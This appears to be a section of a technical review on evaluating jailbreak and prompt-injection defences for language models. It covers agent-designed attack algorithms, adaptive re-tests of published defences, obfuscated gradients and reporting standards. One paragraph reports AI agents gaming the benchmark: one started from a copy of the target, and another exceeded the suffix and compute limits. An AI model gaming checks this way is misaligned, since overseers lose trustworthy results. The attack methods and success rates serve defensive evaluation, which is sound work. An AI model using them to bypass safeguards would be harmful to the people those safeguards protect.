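### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

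*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) compares attack algorithms by having each one try to make a model output ten random tokens. With harmful requests, it is hard to tell whether an algorithm searches well or merely suits a particular judge. Random tokens involve no refusal to overcome and no harmful content to judge, so the loss on the target measures only the search. Each algorithm gets 10¹⁷ operations, counted as two per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass.

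They ran 33 published methods this way and used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to improve the settings of 25 of them over 100 trials each. They also gave AI agents the code of the earlier methods and a script for measuring the loss, and had them write better attacks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 124 versions in the random-target run. The table gives the loss on targets not used in development, where lower is better.

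| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best earlier method) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| One of the two best Claude-designed methods | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

If these losses are averages per token, as seems likely from their size, a loss of 4.43 means a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 1.85 means 16%.

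Tuning alone made GCG perform as well as the best untuned method of the 33, which averaged 3.23. Beating GCG at its default settings may therefore be very weak evidence that a new algorithm is better. The Claude-designed method improved further on average, and the gain carried over to Llama 3 8B, which the agents had not used, but the method did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2 7B.

Most of the gains came from recombining known methods. The agent's best line of work started from ADC, an existing attack that treats tokens as continuous mixtures, and added a gradient-rescaling method from another paper. ADC by itself averaged 4.47, no better than GCG. The agent then adjusted settings over dozens of versions. It came closest to new ideas in how it disturbed a search that had stopped improving. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamental novelty and report that agents depended heavily on the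 library of earlier methods, but they regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

The choice of agent also mattered. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude on Qwen2.5, with a loss of 0.24. GPT-5.5 reached a loss of 2.10, only slightly better than the best tuned baseline in that comparison (2.45), and GLM-5.1 did worse than the baseline, at 3.64.

Some agents also got around the rules. GPT-5.5 started its search from a copy of the target, which cut the loss to 0.04 without improving the algorithm. The researchers excluded that version. In another run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and started new searches from the best suffix of earlier ones, so each result used more computation than the budget allowed.

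The random-target ranking leaves out much of what makes a jailbreak work. In it, T-GCG and two other GCG variants, Faster-GCG and SlotGCG, averaged between 9.9 and 11.3, far behind plain GCG. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a low rank doesn't prove a method is weak, because they removed jailbreak-specific components. Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE attack averaged about 16, near the bottom, although it had doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. That gain came from using a judge of harmfulness, which is no use when the target is random. The benchmark also places the target straight after the input, so it doesn't test which part of a reasoning model's output an attack should target.

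The agent-designed methods also worked outside the benchmark. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a chat model trained to resist prompt injection, the best of them succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gave 56% for the best baseline, so the size of the lead depends on how much effort goes into tuning the older methods. On gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reasoning model that classifies content for safety, the best agent-designed method succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with under 50% for earlier methods.

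### What a failed low-budget search can show

A failed search shows that one attack with one target needs more compute than the search used, but the model may still be easy to break in another way. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on only 36% of requests within ten steps, while PAIR succeeded on 98%. PAIR needed 31.3 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, roughly a third of what a single GCG step takes on a model of that size.

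A weak attack can also rank models incorrectly. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, looked less safe than the original under GCG (67% against 36%) but safer under PAIR (75% against 98%). Kim and colleagues expected their ranking to hold under a stronger attack, but this reversal is a reason to run one before relying on the ranking.

A failed attack is more informative if the tester also runs the same search on an undefended copy of the model. If the search fails there too, it was too weak to test the defence. If it succeeds only on the undefended copy, the defence has made that particular attack harder, which is a real but limited benefit.

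The loss helps to explain why an attack failed. If the target string becomes likely but the answer stays safe, as in some of the attacks on TARS, more steps towards the same target probably won't help, and the tester should choose another. If the loss hardly falls, the search never got far enough to test the defence. A curve of success against budget is more informative than a single figure, because a curve that is still rising at the last step suggests that the budget ran out too early. We can't tell from Tan and colleagues' 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b after 200 steps whether another 300 would have changed much.

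The number of requests also limits what a test can show. If 50 independent requests produce no successes, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

With those checks, a developer can conclude from a failed search that used little compute that someone running public code on one processor for an hour or so probably won't jailbreak the model that way. This assurance doesn't last long, because a method like Soft-GCG can run dozens of searches in the same hour.

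## Re-testing published defences with adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks that predate it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences, choosing attack methods for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

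### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

The group used gradient search, reinforcement learning, human testers and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them against the defended system and uses the most promising ones to propose better ones.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, made five attempts per session, and saw the response and a score after each one. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries per case. More than 500 people took part in the human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes.

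| Defence | What it does | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful representations | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | Over 95% (search) |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
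| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% (search) |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
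| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence (search) |

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten defences target prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues kept each original paper's benchmark where they could, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences.

The gradient attack on RPO was ordinary GCG, run on the model with the defence in place. The paper doesn't use GCG on any other defence, so the 96% is its only gradient result. It calls gradient attacks unreliable because the space of possible prompts is vast and discrete, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

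The reinforcement-learning attacker targeted the two jailbreak defences using a score that combined a safety classifier's result with the probability of a harmful target text. Using that score on a reasoning model requires deciding where in the output the target text belongs, as with GCG.

Human testers succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the humans' advantage came from having many people try.

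### What this says about reasoning models

None of the 12 defences relies on the model's reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether defences that do, such as TARS, would fail in the same way.

Nasr and colleagues did test prompt injection on reasoning models. The benchmark's standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, depending on the defence. GPT-5 Mini was still the hardest of the four models to attack in most settings. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the attack's success rates on this model, but they didn't test this.

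The human competition also included Gemini 2.5 Flash in two versions, a standard one and one with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded when the model had no added defence.

| Scenario | Standard | With the thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, first scenario | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Office tasks, second scenario | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Slack messages, first scenario | 9.3% | 4.7% |
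| Slack messages, second scenario | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Travel booking | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Attackers did better against the thinking version in three scenarios and worse in two. Participants chose what to attack and how often, so small differences are weak evidence, but these results show no consistent benefit from reasoning.

The best evidence on jailbreaks comes from the similar attackers that Shah and colleagues trained. The attack method carried over to reasoning models. Nearly every defence was found to fail, with at least one possible exception, activation consistency training.

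### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

A defence can also look strong because it stops the attacker's optimiser from working. The best-known cases come from image classification, where attackers make tiny changes to a picture's pixels so that a model mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left the attacker without a useful gradient, although altered images that fooled the model still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

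| Type of obfuscation | Example | Accuracy under the defenders' attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Counterpart in a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Converting pixel values into discrete codes | 50% | 0% | Picking one token at a time |
| Stochastic gradients | Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% | A different trace in each sample |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Cleaning the image with a long generative process | 46% | 9% | Thousands of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones |

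The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues simply averaged the gradient over random samples. With t for a random transformation of the image x, and f for the classifier's output,

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

so a modest number of samples at each step gives a usable estimate of the right-hand side. For another randomised defence, ten samples were enough.

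The team behind the image-cleaning defence had also ruled out an attack through the whole system, because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally, but calculated the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. This was roughly true, since a good cleaning step changes an image very little.

Obfuscation can also weaken a model's training. The defenders combined discrete pixel codes with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same training achieved without the codes, because the model had learned to resist a weak attack. A developer who trains a reasoning model against GCG suffixes aimed at the start of the trace could make the same mistake.

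### Does a long trace only block the optimiser?

Kim and colleagues thought a search aimed at the final answer would take too much computation. The researchers who proposed random resizing thought the same about a stronger attack on their defence. They had also tested an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, and it failed because it worked only for those patterns. An attack on a reasoning model could fail for the same reason if it uses a few stored traces.

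But the two methods that broke the image defences don't transfer directly. Random resizing doesn't depend on the image, so averaging the gradient over samples covers everything. The trace does depend on the suffix, which adds a second term:

∇p(y | x, s) = E_z[ ∇p(y | x, s, z) ] + E_z[ p(y | x, s, z) · ∇ log p(z | x, s) ]

The first term measures how the suffix changes the answer after a given trace. The second measures how the suffix changes which traces the model writes. In the drinks example, suppose a new suffix doubles the probability of the hot-drinks trace to 0.40, cuts the probability of the cold-drinks trace to 0.50, and leaves the answer probabilities after each trace unchanged. The probability of "Tea" rises from 0.135 to 0.251, but an attacker who averaged only the first term would see no improvement. Estimating the second term requires REINFORCE or a similar method, which gives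 noisier estimates.

The method used against the image-cleaning defence has no obvious equivalent for reasoning models. It worked because the cleaned image looked like the original, whereas a 1,000-token reasoning trace isn't an approximate copy of the prompt.

The analogy with image defences also fails in a way that favours the defender, because reasoning can improve the model's judgement. The model can use it to work out what a request would lead to and to check a rule. Discrete pixel codes and random resizing did nothing to help a classifier recognise an attacked image, so accuracy fell to zero once an attacker got around them. Attacks that use no gradients can separate better judgement from gradient blocking, since the trace has no gradient to block. Longer thinking made OpenAI's o1 models more resistant to several attacks of this kind, including those of human testers, so at least some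 of the benefit did not come from blocking gradients. Results on later models are mixed, so the same can't be assumed of a new one.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which should be at least as strong because they have more information. This is a poor test for language models, because PAIR often beats GCG on chat models that have no special defence. Another warning sign is that an attack with no limit on its strength still fails. The o1 models didn't show this sign, since soft tokens of unlimited length reached success rates near 100% through a full trace.

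Passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases. They were concerned with defences that add random noise, the group that most resembles a sampled trace.

### One success and many failures

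An attacker needs only one working method to bypass a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, which experiments can't do. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

How much a failure tells us depends on the strength of the attack. Let V be the event that some feasible attack breaks the model, and q the chance that the attack in the test would find a weakness if one exists. After a failed attack,

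P(V | failure) = P(V)(1 − q) / [ P(V)(1 − q) + 1 − P(V) ]

Suppose a tester starts out 80% sure that the model is vulnerable, which seems reasonable given the record of published defences. If the attack would succeed against a vulnerable model 90% of the time, a failed attack lowers the tester's confidence to 29%. If it would succeed only 10% of the time, a failed attack lowers that confidence only to 78%. A single genuine success raises it to 100%.

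In published attacks on circuit breakers, ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, Geisler and colleagues' sampled objective on 23%, Sabbaghi and colleagues' guided search on 44%, and the reinforcement-learning attacker on 100%. The experiments used different requests and judges, so the differences between these figures are approximate. But testing with ordinary GCG alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

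One successful attack refutes a claim about a defence only if the claim was specific and the success was real. A single jailbreak doesn't refute a developer's claim that an attacker with a certain budget succeeds on 5% of requests. People also disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak.

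### The case for a limited budget

Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power isn't meaningful. A defence that takes ten seconds to break, they say, is no more secure than an equally robust one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise say they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break.

Real attackers have limits, so a company deciding whether to add a defence needs to know how much harder it makes an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure this, but their results help. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 71%. The median leaves out searches that never succeeded, so it understates the added difficulty. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to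 39%.

The computation needed for an attack falls as algorithms improve, and once an attacker publishes a working prompt, others can use it without running the attack themselves. A provider can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious queries, but it can't stop someone from running GCG on an open-weight model at home. For those models, a defence that increases the required computation tenfold offers little protection.

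Both kinds of test are useful as long as nobody confuses them. A limited-budget test estimates the resources an attack needs today, but it is misleading to present the result as evidence that the model is robust.

### What developers disclose

Major developers have moved towards adaptive testing over the past year. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported results on a filtered set of StrongReject requests and on known prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests with attackers that change their strategy over several turns in response to the model's answers. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI had not used these attackers to train it.

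This test is stronger than a fixed set of prompts but weaker than training an attacker against the finished model, a step the card's account of the test doesn't mention. The section on robustness doesn't mention gradient-based attacks either, although OpenAI has the weights and published the soft-token experiments on o1. The company ran the jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the results measure the model alone. On a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

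OpenAI reports that the defence success rate against prompt injection through outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new rate. The card also includes a Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks, whose estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

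Anthropic also tests against adaptive attackers, and one of its system cards includes results from a live bug bounty. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the same card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer than that.

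The results for harmful requests were less consistent. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models when a harmful request came in a single message. The company's November card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again has a section on prompt injection (contents list in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Outside testers found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises almost never worked. The strongest adaptive attack, a tree search, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the goals.

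That figure came from a majority vote of three judge models. A later version that added Fable 5.1, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five judges to agree. This change can greatly affect the results. If each judge independently flagged 10% of harmless answers and 80% of harmful ones, a majority of three would flag 2.8% of the harmless answers and 90% of the harmful ones, while four out of five would flag only 0.05% and 74%. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference in practice is probably smaller.

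### What an evaluation should report

Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to make specific, testable claims, such as an accuracy figure for a stated size of image change and level of attacker access. Claims about a reasoning model need more detail.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target position | Whether the search aimed at the start of the trace, its end or the final answer, and whether it used stored traces or new ones |
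| Budget | Steps, candidates per step, calls to the model and tokens generated, including any used to train the attacker |
| Sampling | Temperature, thinking budget, outputs per prompt, and whether one harmful output counts as a success |
| Trace visibility | Whether the attacker could read the trace, and whether the judge graded it |
| Judge | The model or people used, the threshold, and the error rate on answers labelled by hand |

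Evaluators need to take particular care with the judge when the attacker optimises against it. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which was not useful evidence about the defence, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each test case by the strongest attack on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of requests, at least one of them could succeed on anywhere from 40% to 80% of requests, and the exact figure can't be calculated from their separate averages.

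A complete claim about a defence might read like this invented example. An attacker with the model's weights searched for 20-token suffixes that raised the expected harm of the final answer, using 500 steps, with four new traces and 512 candidates per step. The search succeeded on 14 of 200 requests with the defence, and the same search succeeded on 160 without it. An attack counted as a success if at least one of ten outputs had harmful text in the trace or the answer, both of which the attacker could read. The model generated these outputs at temperature 1 with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens. A classifier judged the outputs first, and two people confirmed each success. The classifier missed 8% of harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample.

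If another team repeats that search and succeeds on 60 requests, the original figure was probably wrong. If they need ten times the budget to reach 60, the original figure is still correct for the smaller budget, and developers have learned what a stronger attack can do.
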